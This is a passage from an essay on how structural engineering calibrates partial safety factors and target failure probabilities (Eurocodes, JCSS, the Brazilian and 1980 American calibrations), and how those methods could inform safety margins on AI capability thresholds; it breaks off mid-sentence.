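A record snowfall and a record storm are unlikely to coincide, so when a design has several variable loads, the annex applies the full sensitivity factor of 0.7 only to the leading one. It multiplies the factor for any accompanying load by 0.4, which gives 0.28. With a β of 3.8, the design value of a normally distributed accompanying load is only 1.06 standard deviations above its mean.

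A partial factor can also be the product of several smaller ones. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) builds the factor for a variable load from three parts, which cover how much the load varies over time, features that stay constant (such as how a roof's shape affects the snow on it), and error in the model that turns loads into forces.

### Calibrating one set of factors for many structures

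Factors derived in this way fit only one mix of strength and load. Köhler illustrates the problem with a beam supported at each end, which carries a permanent load spread along its span and a variable load at its midpoint. Doubling the span quadruples the bending from the permanent load but only doubles the bending from the variable load, so the mix of loads changes with the span.

Köhler first chose factors that give a 6-metre beam the target β of 4.2. A single safety factor of 2.51 does this, but by his formulas it gives a 3-metre beam a β of 3.8 and a 12-metre beam a β of 4.7, so the shorter beam is about 60 times as likely to fail as the longer one. Partial factors of 1.18 on strength, 1.10 on the permanent load and 1.31 on the central load keep both beams within 0.1 of the target.

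He then searched for the best factors over a range of spans. The squared deviations from the target added up to 1.88 with the single factor and 0.026 with partial factors. Changing the single factor raises or lowers every beam's reliability together, while changing one partial factor affects some beams more than others.

Code writers do the same for all the materials, loads and types of failure that a code covers. The procedures that Sørensen and Slobbe and colleagues describe have much in common:

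1. Choose a target β, and decide how many factors to use and which uncertainties each will cover.
2. List the design situations within the code's scope, and weight each one by how often it occurs in practice.
3. Give every uncertain quantity a probability distribution.
4. Choose trial factors, and design a member for each situation that only just passes the check.
5. Calculate the β of each member, usually with FORM.
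6. Adjust the factors and repeat until the members are as close to the target as possible.
7. Round the results and review them with engineering judgement.

The usual measure of closeness is the weighted sum of squared deviations, which the code writers try to minimise:

Σ w × (β − target β)²

The sum runs over all design situations, and w is the weight of each. Because each miss is squared, a member that misses the target by 0.5 counts 25 times as much as one that misses by 0.1.

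This formula penalises excess safety as heavily as a shortfall, although a collapse usually costs far more than spare steel. An alternative formula penalises a shortfall of 0.5 more than four times as heavily as an excess of the same size. When Slobbe and colleagues switched to it, the factor they were calibrating rose from 1.53 to 1.59. It made almost no difference in the calibration by Nadolski and colleagues, where most structural members were already close to the target.

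Some early code writers compared the members' sizes instead of their β values, which takes much less computing. *Comparison of reliability- and design-based code calibrations* (2021) found that the two approaches give significantly different factors. It recommends comparing sizes while developing a code's format and comparing β values for the final calibration.

Sørensen's own example combines three materials, two variable loads and nine proportions of variable to permanent load, which makes 54 situations with equal weights. He calibrated the factors for three targets:

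| Quantity | Coefficient of variation | Factor at β = 3.8 | Factor at β = 4.3 | Factor at β = 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel strength | 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
| Concrete strength | 0.15 | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Timber strength | 0.20 | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.45 |
| Load from people and furniture | 0.20 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| Environmental load | 0.40 | 1.39 | 1.60 | 1.83 |

Raising the target from 3.8 to 4.8 adds about 5 percent to the factor for steel but 32 percent to the factor for environmental loads. The choice of target therefore has the largest effect on the factors for the most uncertain quantities.

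Better knowledge allows a smaller partial factor. Slobbe and colleagues compared two formulas for predicting the shear strength of concrete slabs without shear reinforcement. The formula in the Eurocode for concrete needed a factor of 1.53. A more accurate formula, from an international model code, needed only 1.36 and allowed designers to count on about 13 percent more strength for the same reliability. Similarly, a more accurate test of dangerous capabilities would justify a smaller factor for evaluation error.

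The same researchers also looked into the history of the Eurocode's existing factor of 1.5 for concrete. They got contradictory accounts from the background documents and from experts about which uncertainties it was meant to cover. Anthropic's sixfold buffer had a similar defect, because it was not divided into parts for separate uncertainties.

A calibration usually has more than one solution, because a larger factor on strength can make up for smaller factors on loads. With a target reliability index of 3.8, Nadolski and colleagues obtained the same reliability with snow factors from 1.6 to 2.8 by adjusting the other factors to match. They chose the set closest to the factors already in use. Code writers who borrow only one factor from such a set may end up with a different reliability.

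### A calibration of the Brazilian codes

Brazil's structural codes have used partial factors since the 1970s, but their writers chose the factors from experience rather than reliability theory. *Reliability-based calibration of main Brazilian structural design codes* is the first comprehensive attempt to calibrate them, for steel and concrete buildings.

The researchers gathered strength tests on more than 39,000 concrete cylinders cast across Brazil between 2011 and 2016, about 9,000 reinforcing bars, and more than 4,000 of the steel strands used to compress concrete beams. They had much less data on loads. They took wind statistics from outdated design charts and simulated the load from people and furniture.

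They also needed to know how accurately engineers estimate the weight of a building. They sent the plans of one building to a number of design offices and measured how much the estimates of twelve engineers differed. Weighing all the material entering and leaving real construction sites would have been ideal, but it was too difficult. Comparing estimates captures disagreement between engineers but misses any error that they all make.

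The calibration covered 283 concrete members and 360 steel ones, each under 49 combinations of permanent, floor and wind load, for a total of 31,507 design situations. The search for the best factors took more than 11 million reliability calculations. The target was a β of 3.0 over 50 years, rounded up from the average of 2.93 calculated for the existing factors.

| Member | Average β before | Average β after | Lowest β before | Lowest β after |
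|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced concrete beams in bending | 2.95 | 3.23 | 1.87 | 2.31 |
| Reinforced concrete slabs | 2.62 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 2.13 |
| Reinforced concrete columns | 3.21 | 3.38 | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| Prestressed concrete beams | 2.64 | 2.87 | 1.52 | 1.97 |
| Steel beams in bending | 2.72 | 2.86 | 1.69 | 2.09 |
| Steel members in tension | 3.32 | 3.40 | 1.74 | 2.17 |
| Bolted steel connections | 3.07 | 3.07 | 1.94 | 2.23 |

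The spread of β narrowed for every type of member, and the lowest values rose more than the averages. For the least reliable prestressed beam, the calculated chance of failure over 50 years fell from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 41.

BSI's annex describes these failure probabilities as notional values that are useful for calibrating codes and comparing structures but do not necessarily match actual failure rates. They also depend heavily on the assumed loads. The Brazilian researchers used a coefficient of variation of 0.40 for the highest floor load in 50 years, while several earlier studies of the same codes used 0.25 or less. The researchers give the larger value as one reason their β values are lower.

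The calibration left the factors on materials almost unchanged. It reduced the factor on permanent loads and raised the factors on floor and wind loads. It also gave less weight to whichever of those two was not the main load. The sensitivity factors showed that floor and wind loads were the largest sources of uncertainty for most types of member, so the existing factors on them were too small.

The new factors changed the average design load by between −3 and +2.5 percent, depending on the material and load types. The calibration therefore made reliability more uniform mainly by moving the margin to where the uncertainty was, at little extra cost. Raising the reliability target to the Eurocodes' 3.8 would have been much more expensive, increasing average design loads by 17.5 to 20 percent for concrete and 9.5 to 14 percent for steel.

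Even so, the researchers do not yet recommend using the new factors. Brazil is updating its wind code, which could change the results significantly. The rule they used to combine floor and wind loads is known to underestimate the combined effect, and experts still disagree about some of the statistics. The researchers do trust the general direction of the changes, because they used the same assumptions to calculate reliability before and after the calibration.

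### What is lost with one set of factors

Reliability can still vary widely when one set of factors serves many structures. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, measured this variation across 810 design situations, weighted by how common each one is. With the Eurocodes' standard factors of 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for all variable loads, the reliability index β averaged 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. The least reliable design therefore has a calculated probability of failure about 2,400 times that of the most reliable one.

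The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found an even wider range when it applied the factors individual countries have chosen. β ranged from 2.9 for a floor slab under Latvia's rules to 6.8 for a masonry wall under the United Kingdom's. A wall with a β of 6.8 contains far more material than it needs to meet a target of 3.8.

Much of the spread comes from giving wind, snow and floor loads the same factor, although some are much harder to predict than others. When Köhler and colleagues calibrated the loads separately, the factors were 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow, 1.60 for floor loads and 1.19 for permanent loads. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining variation was between materials, whose factors they had not changed.

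Nadolski and colleagues found a larger improvement for steel structures. With a target β of 2.3, separate factors for the three variable loads cut the standard deviation of β from 0.45 to 0.08. They also tried a single factor that varied with the proportion of variable load, but this reduced the sum of squared deviations by only about 10 percent, and they judged the simpler rule better. Extra factors are worth their complexity when they separate quantities whose uncertainties really differ.

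The committee revising the Eurocodes has nevertheless kept 1.35 and 1.50. Its chair, Formichi (2025), quotes the reasons in a presentation, *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, from the background report *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*. In that report, Vrouwenvelder, Dimova and colleagues call the existing values an acceptable compromise and advise caution about such a large change because its theoretical basis is open to question, the existing factors have no bad record that makes a change urgent, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The discussion was still under way when Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) proposed their own method in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*.

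Uncertainty about the inputs can also outweigh what a calibration gains. Nadolski and colleagues recalculated β for their recommended factors with the most and least favourable plausible inputs instead of the middle ones. The two results differed by 1.1 on average. A range of that width centred on 2.3 covers failure probabilities from about 1 in 25 to about 1 in 460. With the middle inputs, the standard deviation of β between members was only 0.13. The calibration had made reliability very consistent between members, but its absolute level remained much less certain.

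## Choosing a target failure probability

Calibration can make structures equally reliable, but someone first has to decide how reliable they should be. According to Formichi, the new Eurocode for the basis of design lists four considerations: the deaths, injuries and economic losses a failure could cause; the way the structure would fail; the public's aversion to such failures; and the expense of preventing them. The way a structure fails matters because a beam that sags visibly before it breaks gives people time to leave.

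In practice the choice is rougher. According to Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, code writers usually sort structures into a few classes by the consequences of failure, pick a minimum reliability for each class, and convert it into partial factors.

### The Eurocode targets

The first generation of the Eurocode EN 1990 has three consequence classes. It recommends a minimum β for each class over two reference periods (a reference period is the length of time a failure probability covers).

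| Consequences of failure | Example | β for 1 year | Chance of failure in 1 year | β for 50 years | Chance of failure in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Farm building | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| High | Grandstand | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

The second generation of the Eurocode keeps a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years as its central reference value. Formichi notes that it adds a consequence class at each end of the scale and leaves the final choice of target to national authorities. In the European text, CEN's *Eurocode* (2023), the annex on reliability and calibration is guidance, not a requirement.

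If failures in different years are independent, the one-year probability P₁ and the 50-year probability P₅₀ are related by:

P₅₀ = 1 − (1 − P₁)⁵⁰

For small probabilities this is almost the same as multiplying by 50. A chance of 1 in 770,000 per year becomes about 1 in 15,000 over 50 years, which is a β of 3.8, as in the table. The other two rows match the table less closely. A one-year β of 4.2 converts to 3.2 instead of 3.3, and 5.2 converts to 4.4 instead of 4.3.

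Independence is a reasonable assumption for the wind, but a beam has much the same strength every year. If strength were the only uncertainty, a beam that survived its first year would survive all 50, so its one-year and 50-year failure probabilities would be equal. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) calculates the effect for a typical concrete bridge. The Dutch highways authority requires a β of 4.3 over 100 years for new bridges, which would be a failure risk of about 1 in 12 million per year if spread evenly. The calculated risk was highest at the start of the bridge's life, at about 1 in 2 million per year, because weak bridges tend to fail early.

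The origin of the Eurocode values is also unclear. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, found no documentation of how code writers arrived at the one-year target of 4.7. He considers it high compared with both the results of cost-benefit calculations and the reliability that Eurocode designs achieve. He also points out that one annex of EN 1990 calls the values minimums, which apply to every structure, while another calls the same values targets, which in this sense apply only to the average.

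Other code writers chose different targets. *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (Vrouwenvelder, 2023) lists one-year target reliability indices of 4.2 from Scandinavian guidelines of 1978 and 4.7 from a German standard of 1981. The corresponding failure probabilities differ by a factor of ten. People in Scandinavia and Germany presumably value their lives about equally, so the difference may arise partly because code writers often infer targets from older designs.

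### Targets that depend on the cost of safety

Two buildings whose collapse would be equally bad can differ in how much it costs to make them safer. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group of reliability specialists, therefore varies its targets with both consequences and costs. The table in JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives these values for one year:

| Relative cost of added safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
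|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1,000,000) |

The committee considers the middle cell the most common case. It measures the consequences of failure by dividing the combined cost of construction and failure by the cost of construction. Consequences are minor if this ratio is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5 and large from 5 to 10. If the ratio is above 10 and the losses are also large in absolute terms, the committee calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built.

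The committee also recommends a higher target reliability for parts that would fail suddenly, and allows a lower one for structures meant to last less than about ten years. It recommends a lower target where the coefficient of variation of the load or the strength exceeds 40 percent, because high reliability then becomes prohibitively expensive.

### Deriving the cheapest target

The table comes from cost-benefit analysis, and Vrouwenvelder gives a simplified version of the reasoning. Let X be the amount of strength a builder adds, and suppose that the yearly failure probability P falls exponentially as X grows:

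P = exp(−X/a)

Here a is the amount of strength that divides the failure probability by e, or about 2.7. If a unit of strength costs C₁, a failure costs C_f, the structure stands for n years and the other construction costs are C₀, the expected total cost is:

C₀ + C₁X + n × C_f × P

More strength raises the second term and lowers the third. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to X is zero, which gives:

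P = (a × C₁) ÷ (n × C_f)

The numerator is the cost of dividing the failure probability by 2.7. In an invented example, that cost is $10,000 for an office building that will stand for 50 years, and a collapse would cost $20 million. The best yearly failure probability is then 10,000 ÷ (50 × 20,000,000), or 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss over 50 years $10,000. Spending another $10,000 on strength would reduce that loss by only about $6,300, while spending $10,000 less would increase it by about $17,200.

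If the building cost $10 million, the ratio of total cost to construction cost would be 3. The result therefore matches the middle cell of the JCSS table. If strength cost ten times as much, the best failure probability would be ten times as high.

Köhler's fuller derivation discounts future losses at an interest rate γ, assumes buildings become obsolete at a yearly rate ω, and replaces n with 1 ÷ (γ + ω). With an interest rate of 3 percent and an obsolescence rate of 2 percent, n becomes 20 and the best probability in the example rises to 1 in 40,000.

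He also shows that the best design depends on how much each addition of strength lowers the failure probability, not on the total failure probability. For example, a mistake in the drawings that would bring the building down however strong the beams were raises the total probability but gives no reason to change the beams.

### A separate limit for lives

The cheapest design may still be too dangerous for the people inside. Köhler therefore adds a limit that depends on how much a society is willing to pay to save one more life, W, and on the expected number of deaths in a failure, N:

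−dP/dX ≤ C₁ × (γ + ω) ÷ (W × N)

The left side is the reduction in the yearly failure probability from one more unit of strength. If the reduction is larger than the right side, the extra strength would save lives for less than W each, and the builder has to add it. With the exponential formula for P, the limit becomes:

P ≤ a × C₁ × (γ + ω) ÷ (W × N)

Suppose a collapse of the office building would kill ten people on average. For the United States, Köhler gives a W of about $2.8 million at 3 percent interest. The limit is then 10,000 × 0.05 ÷ 28,000,000, or about 1 in 56,000. This is stricter than the 1 in 40,000 that minimizes cost, so the limit becomes the target.

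Köhler's figures come from the Life Quality Index, a measure of what a national economy can afford to spend on reducing risk. He stresses that they do not measure the value of a person, but they vary greatly between countries. The figure for Mali is $48,000, so with the other inputs unchanged, the formula would allow the same building there to be nearly 60 times as likely to collapse.

*Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* warns that the index may permit greater risks to life than current design methods do. Where the failure of one member could kill many people, it recommends keeping the reliability that accepted practice already provides.

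### Risk limits proposed for AI

An AI developer could in principle run the same calculation, but the cost of a catastrophe and the effect of a margin on its probability are much harder to estimate than the price of steel. Proposals for AI have mostly borrowed their targets from other industries instead.

Koessler and colleagues propose a procedure for setting thresholds but do not specify an acceptable probability of harm. A regulator or company would first choose the highest probability it will accept for a given harm, then trace the steps by which a model could contribute to that harm, and find the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. That level would help set the threshold, along with expert judgement and other considerations.

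Most regulators outside AI seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's. They suggest that a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary. Maritime regulators have attempted one, using company revenues to estimate benefits. Doing the same for AI would leave out much of the value of scientific advances.

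*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests numbers, starting from a survey of the limits that regulators set for accidents killing at least 1,000 people. The highest frequency that regulators tolerated ranged from 1 in 10,000 per year in Britain to 1 in 10 billion per year for hazardous facilities in the Czech Republic. Britain's safety regulator adopted its limit in 1991 and later tightened it tenfold. Regulators often set a second limit about 100 times lower, below which they consider a risk broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

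The IAPS researchers tentatively recommend that AI companies set the risk threshold for their highest safety level in this range, and the threshold for the level below it about 100 times lower. Both thresholds would apply to the risk before the company adds safeguards. The researchers also recommend stricter limits for events that would kill more people.

They contrast this with Anthropic's provisional threshold at the time, under which a model would reach the highest level once AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. They cite an estimate that the risk of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people without AI is above 1 percent per year. If AI had to match that risk, the threshold would be at least 100 times as high as the most permissive limit in the survey, and it would rise whenever the threat from other sources grew. They therefore prefer an absolute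 limit on the risk that AI adds.

The proposed range rules out very high risks, but it spans a factor of a million, which is too wide to determine which margin a developer should use. A limit also needs a unit, such as risk per developer per year or total risk per year. If a regulator allows each of ten developers a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year.

Koessler and colleagues discuss several further objections. There have been few incidents from which to estimate the risks. A company that must stay under a limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and can do so because the risks are uncertain. A general-purpose model can also contribute to harm in so many ways that regulators have to decide which ones count. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can check the estimates or have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack. They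 add that companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, but don't state it. The EU Code of Practice also lets companies choose the acceptable level.

### From tolerable harm to a target for the margin

A model can cross a threshold without its developer knowing and still cause no catastrophe, so a limit on catastrophes must be converted into a limit on undetected crossings before it can serve as a target for a margin.

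Dutch engineers already make a similar conversion for structures. Vrouwenvelder multiplies the probability that a structure fails by the probability that a given person dies if it does, and compares the result with a limit of around 1 in 100,000 per year. The Dutch standard for existing structures uses this approach. De Vries and colleagues report that its one-year minimums for safety are a β of 3.4 for medium consequences and 4.0 for high ones, or failure probabilities of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 32,000. Combined with the limit, these imply that the person's probability of dying in a failure is about 3 percent in the first case and 30 percent in the second.

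The equivalent for AI is:

P(harm) = P(unnoticed crossing) × P(harm, given an unnoticed crossing)

Suppose that a developer releases one model a year, which stays available for a year, and that society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe from a misjudged threshold. Suppose also that a model over the threshold without the stronger safeguards would lead to a catastrophe 1 time in 100. This second figure is invented. The target for the margin is then:

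(1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = 1/100

This is a β of 2.33, far below the Eurocodes' 3.8, because most unnoticed crossings would do no catastrophic harm. The target changes with both inputs:

| Tolerable chance of catastrophe | If 1 in 10 crossings causes one | If 1 in 100 does | If 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 (β = 3.09) | 1 in 100 (β = 2.33) | 1 in 10 (β = 1.28) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 (β = 4.27) | 1 in 10,000 (β = 3.72) | 1 in 1,000 (β = 3.09) |

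The chance of harm after a crossing is the hardest input to estimate. It should include only the harm that the missing safeguards would have prevented, and it depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and what other obstacles they face. An analyst who is unsure of it should use the average of the plausible values, not the middle one. If 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 seem equally likely, the average is 3.7 percent, or 1 in 27. With a tolerable chance of harm of 1 in 10,000, the target failure probability is then about 1 in 370, instead of the 1 in 100 that the middle value would give.

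The two probabilities may also be linked. A model can cross a threshold because outsiders find a way to get more capability out of it than the testers did. If those outsiders are also looking for help with a weapon, harm is more likely than after an ordinary testing mistake. The estimate should therefore apply to the kinds of crossing that tests are likely to miss.

The tolerable risk has to cover all models combined. A developer that releases four equally dangerous models a year would need a target of about 1 in 400 for each, or a β of 2.8. Several developers under one national limit would have to divide that limit in the same way.

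It also makes sense to set the target for each model over the whole time people can use it, and to estimate the chance of harm over the same reference period. If testers underestimate a model, it may be over the threshold from the day of its release, and the chance that they made this mistake does not grow with each year the model is available. Later improvements do add to the chance that the model will cross the threshold, and a longer period gives attackers more time. For a model with downloadable weights, the period has no clear end.

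The main drawback of a wide margin is that developers will sometimes apply strong safeguards to models that do not need them, or delay those models. The reasoning behind the JCSS table favours a strict target where safeguards are inexpensive and barely inconvenience legitimate users. The committee's advice on uncertain quantities favours a looser one, since estimates of a model's capability can easily be wrong by more than 40 percent. But a catastrophe killing thousands would belong in the committee's extreme class, for which it gives no standard target and considers not building at all.

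### Who could set the target

A company choosing its own target would bear only part of the harm from a mistake. Köhler's *Target Reliability II* treats society as the decision maker in structural codes, with code writers acting on its behalf. Private owners may pursue their own interests only within the safety limits society sets. His 2020 note adds that private investors typically use a higher interest rate, which gives future losses less weight. An AI company racing to release a model has a similar reason to discount possible later harm.

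Koessler and colleagues likewise consider regulators the most legitimate choice, and mention public consultation as a way to involve the people who bear the risk. The IAPS researchers would accept either a government body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that strict limits at one company may achieve little if its competitors do not adopt them. An industry body could solve that problem, but its members would still choose how much risk to impose on everyone else.

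Separating the two probabilities makes it easier to divide the work. A government can decide how much harm is tolerable, and its intelligence agencies know more than any AI company about who might attempt an attack, so it could set the permitted chance that a model crosses the threshold unnoticed. The developer, which knows its tests and models best, would have to show that its margin meets that target, and the regulator could check the evidence.

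National authorities can set a target more easily for buildings, because a collapse kills people in the country where the building stands. A model released in one country can help someone cause deaths in another, whose government had no part in choosing the target. Basing the limit on each country's willingness to pay would make this problem worse, since it would count a death in Mali as less than 2 percent of a death in the United States. An international agreement on tolerable harm would have the strongest claim to legitimacy, but a national regulator could set a provisional target much sooner.

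## Calibrating to past practice

The engineers who wrote early probabilistic codes mostly set targets for new designs by calculating how reliable existing designs were and taking a typical result, rather than by working from the costs and consequences of failure. AI developers have no comparable stock of old designs, but one rule in the EU Code of Practice and some of the companies' arguments work in a similar way.

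### The American calibration of 1980

In the 1970s, American design rules for steel, concrete and timber each had their own safety factors. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell tried to find a single set of load factors for all building materials. The US National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, published their results in 1980 as *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*.

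They began with typical members that only just met the rules of 1979, and calculated the reliability index β of each one over 50 years. The results varied widely:

| Existing design | Main loads besides its own weight | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | People and furniture | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Snow | 2.9 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | People and furniture | 2.8 |
| Reinforced concrete beam | Snow | 3.1 |
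| Concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement, failing in shear | People and furniture | 2.0 |
| Brick wall, inspected during construction | People and furniture | 7.4 |
| The same wall, not inspected | People and furniture | 4.7 |
| Steel beam in Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam in Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

Where wind was the main load, β fell to about 2.

Many of the most common beams and columns had a β between 2.5 and 3.0, and engineers generally considered these designs satisfactory. The team therefore set a target β of 3.0 for a building's own weight combined with floor loads or snow, 2.5 for combinations with wind, and 1.75 for combinations with earthquakes. These targets correspond to 50-year failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25.

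The team then searched for the load factors that came closest to these targets across many mixes of loads, comparing members' strengths rather than their β values, and adjusted the results by judgement. The best factor for a building's own weight was about 1.1, but they doubted that the profession would accept such a low number and used 1.2. The main combinations were:

1.2 × own weight + 1.6 × floor load

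1.2 × own weight + 1.3 × wind + 0.5 × floor load

1.2 × own weight + 1.5 × earthquake + 0.5 × floor load

The floor load has a factor of only 0.5 in the last two because it is not the leading load there. Earthquake loads vary far more than wind loads, with a coefficient of variation above 1.0 compared with 0.3 to 0.4. The earthquake factor is only slightly larger than the wind factor, partly because the target for earthquake loads was much lower.

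For typical steel beams, β ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old rules and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new ones. A typical roof beam needed only about 4 percent more bending strength than before, and a typical floor beam about 4 percent less. The American load standard adopted the factors in 1982. They were essentially unchanged about two decades later, when Ellingwood looked back on the work in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*.

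### Why engineers trusted the method

Many buildings designed under the old rules were still standing, and no calculation could supply that evidence. Engineers had also seen the effects of smaller margins. *On the edge of structural code development* (Teichgräber, 2024) gives the example of reinforcing steel in Britain, which had a safety factor of 2.0 in the early 20th century. Steel was scarce in 1939, so the standards body cut the factor to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both.

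Experience of this kind is useful only if new structures resemble the old ones. Ellingwood notes in a retrospective for NIST that setting safety factors by judgement works well while a technology is stable or changes slowly, because code writers have time to learn from failures. Calibration to past practice keeps changes small. The 1980 team wanted the new rules to produce designs that were, on the whole, essentially the same as before.

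Some errors in the calculations also cancel out. Suppose an old beam's mean strength exceeds its mean load by 60 kilonewtons, and engineers believe the standard deviation of the difference is 20, so they calculate a β of 3.0. The true standard deviation is 24, so the true β is 2.5. If they now design a similar beam for a β of 3.0 with the same mistaken figure, they will again make the difference 60 kilonewtons, and the new beam will be as safe as the old one. If a government had instead required a true failure probability of 1 in 740, the same mistake would have produced a beam with a failure probability of 1 in 160.

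The error cancels only if it affects old and new designs equally. If the engineers had underestimated how much the wind varies, and the new building were much lighter and more exposed than the old ones, it would be less safe than they were.

### Uneven and notional targets

A calibration to past practice can carry over differences in safety that nobody chose. Under the 1980 targets, the calculated chance of failure is about 30 times as high for earthquake combinations as for ordinary floor loads. The team noticed the difference and offered possible explanations. For example, the calculations ignored how a building's members and cladding share the wind load, so the true reliability might be higher. The team kept the lower reliability targets because structures did not seem to be having problems, and left the profession to justify or remove the difference.

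The absence of problems is weak evidence about rare loads, since most buildings never experience a severe earthquake. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) reports that Swiss earthquake design has been adequate by today's standards only since 2003, and that only about 15 percent of the country's 2.5 million structures would pass. Nearly all the others had stood without trouble. Nadolski and colleagues consider uneven reliability an inevitable result of calibrating to earlier rules. A code writer can reduce it by calibrating to the average of past designs, as the 1980 team did within each type of load, instead of copying each design, but the average still comes from past practice.

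Another objection is that the calculated probabilities are only notional, as in the Eurocodes. The National Bureau of Standards team also called its probabilities notional, because engineers seldom know the exact probability distributions. Taken literally, the inspected brick wall's β of 7.4 means a failure probability of about 1 in 15 trillion, and no one has enough data on bricks to support that number.

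Proske compared median calculated failure probabilities with observed collapse frequencies:

| Structure | Calculated | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 8,500 | 1.7 |
| Tunnels | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 4,700 | 2.5 |
| Buildings | 1 in 94,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 3.2 |
| Dams | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 3,300 | 1.15 |
| Nuclear power plants | 1 in 49,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 0.9 |

The two columns agree better than the word "notional" suggests, and in most rows the calculation is on the cautious side. But they partly measure different things, because floods are the main cause of bridge collapses, while code calculations mostly concern the strength of individual members.

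Code writers can reply that they only need to compare old and new designs consistently, and that notional probabilities are enough for this. This reply is less useful for AI, because converting a limit on catastrophes into a target for a margin requires multiplying real probabilities. A developer that calibrated its margin to past models could show that a new model was as safe as the old ones by the same measure, but not that any of them was safe enough.

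### Hidden safety

Simple design rules often overestimate loads or underestimate strengths. Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, call the resulting extra margin hidden safety, because the partial factors don't include it. It does no harm while everyone uses the same rules, since the old buildings had it too. But if an engineer replaces a simple rule with an accurate one and keeps the old partial factors, the new building loses that margin and may be less safe.

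The researchers estimated the size of this effect for wind. In the Eurocode, wind load is the product of four quantities: the local wind pressure, the exposure of the site, the effect of the building's shape, and a structural factor for gusts and vibration. An engineer can replace the standard values with results from on-site measurements and wind-tunnel tests. The table shows the average effect of doing so across a representative set of designs, relative to the standard rules.

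| Quantity the engineer measures | Required strength | Yearly failure probability | Extra load factor needed to restore safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 |
| Exposure | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 |

Better information removes the built-in caution, which makes failure more likely, but it also reduces the scatter of the errors, which makes failure less likely. The researchers assumed that the correct values of wind pressure and exposure are both about 80 percent of the Eurocode's on average, so measuring either removes a similar amount of caution. Measuring wind pressure also reduces the scatter (coefficient of variation) from 30 percent to 10 percent, which almost makes up for the lost caution. Measuring exposure reduces the scatter only from 15 percent to 5 percent,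 and the failure probability triples.

An engineer who measures all four quantities and applies the extra factor of 1.20 still needs only 70 percent of the original strength on average, with the same average failure probability as before, because the better method puts strength where it is needed and removes it elsewhere. The exact numbers depend heavily on the researchers' estimates of each model's error, which are hard to check because nobody knows the true loads.

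They also found that "the average reliability of existing designs" can mean two things. The average yearly failure probability in their set was about 3 in 100,000, which is a β of 4.01. The average β was 4.39, or about 1 in 180,000. The two differ because a few weak designs dominate an average of probabilities. Which average they used made almost no difference to the extra factors, as long as they used the same kind for the old and new designs.

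Tests of dangerous capabilities can contain hidden safety too. Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour software tasks were much easier than the AI research they stood in for, and its DNA-screening test can pass designs that would not work. If a developer replaces such tests with more realistic ones and keeps the same numerical margin, it loses the caution the old tests provided. Before switching, it should run both tests on the same models to find out how much of the old margin came from the old test itself. Incomplete elicitation has the opposite effect, because it makes the true margin smaller than it looks.

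### What uneventful releases prove

The closest AI counterpart to a building that has stood for years is a model that people have used without a catastrophe. Suppose that every release has the same chance p of leading to one, and that releases are independent. The chance that n releases in a row are uneventful is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Values of p that make this less than 5 percent are hard to reconcile with a clean record, so the record gives an upper bound on p with 95 percent confidence:

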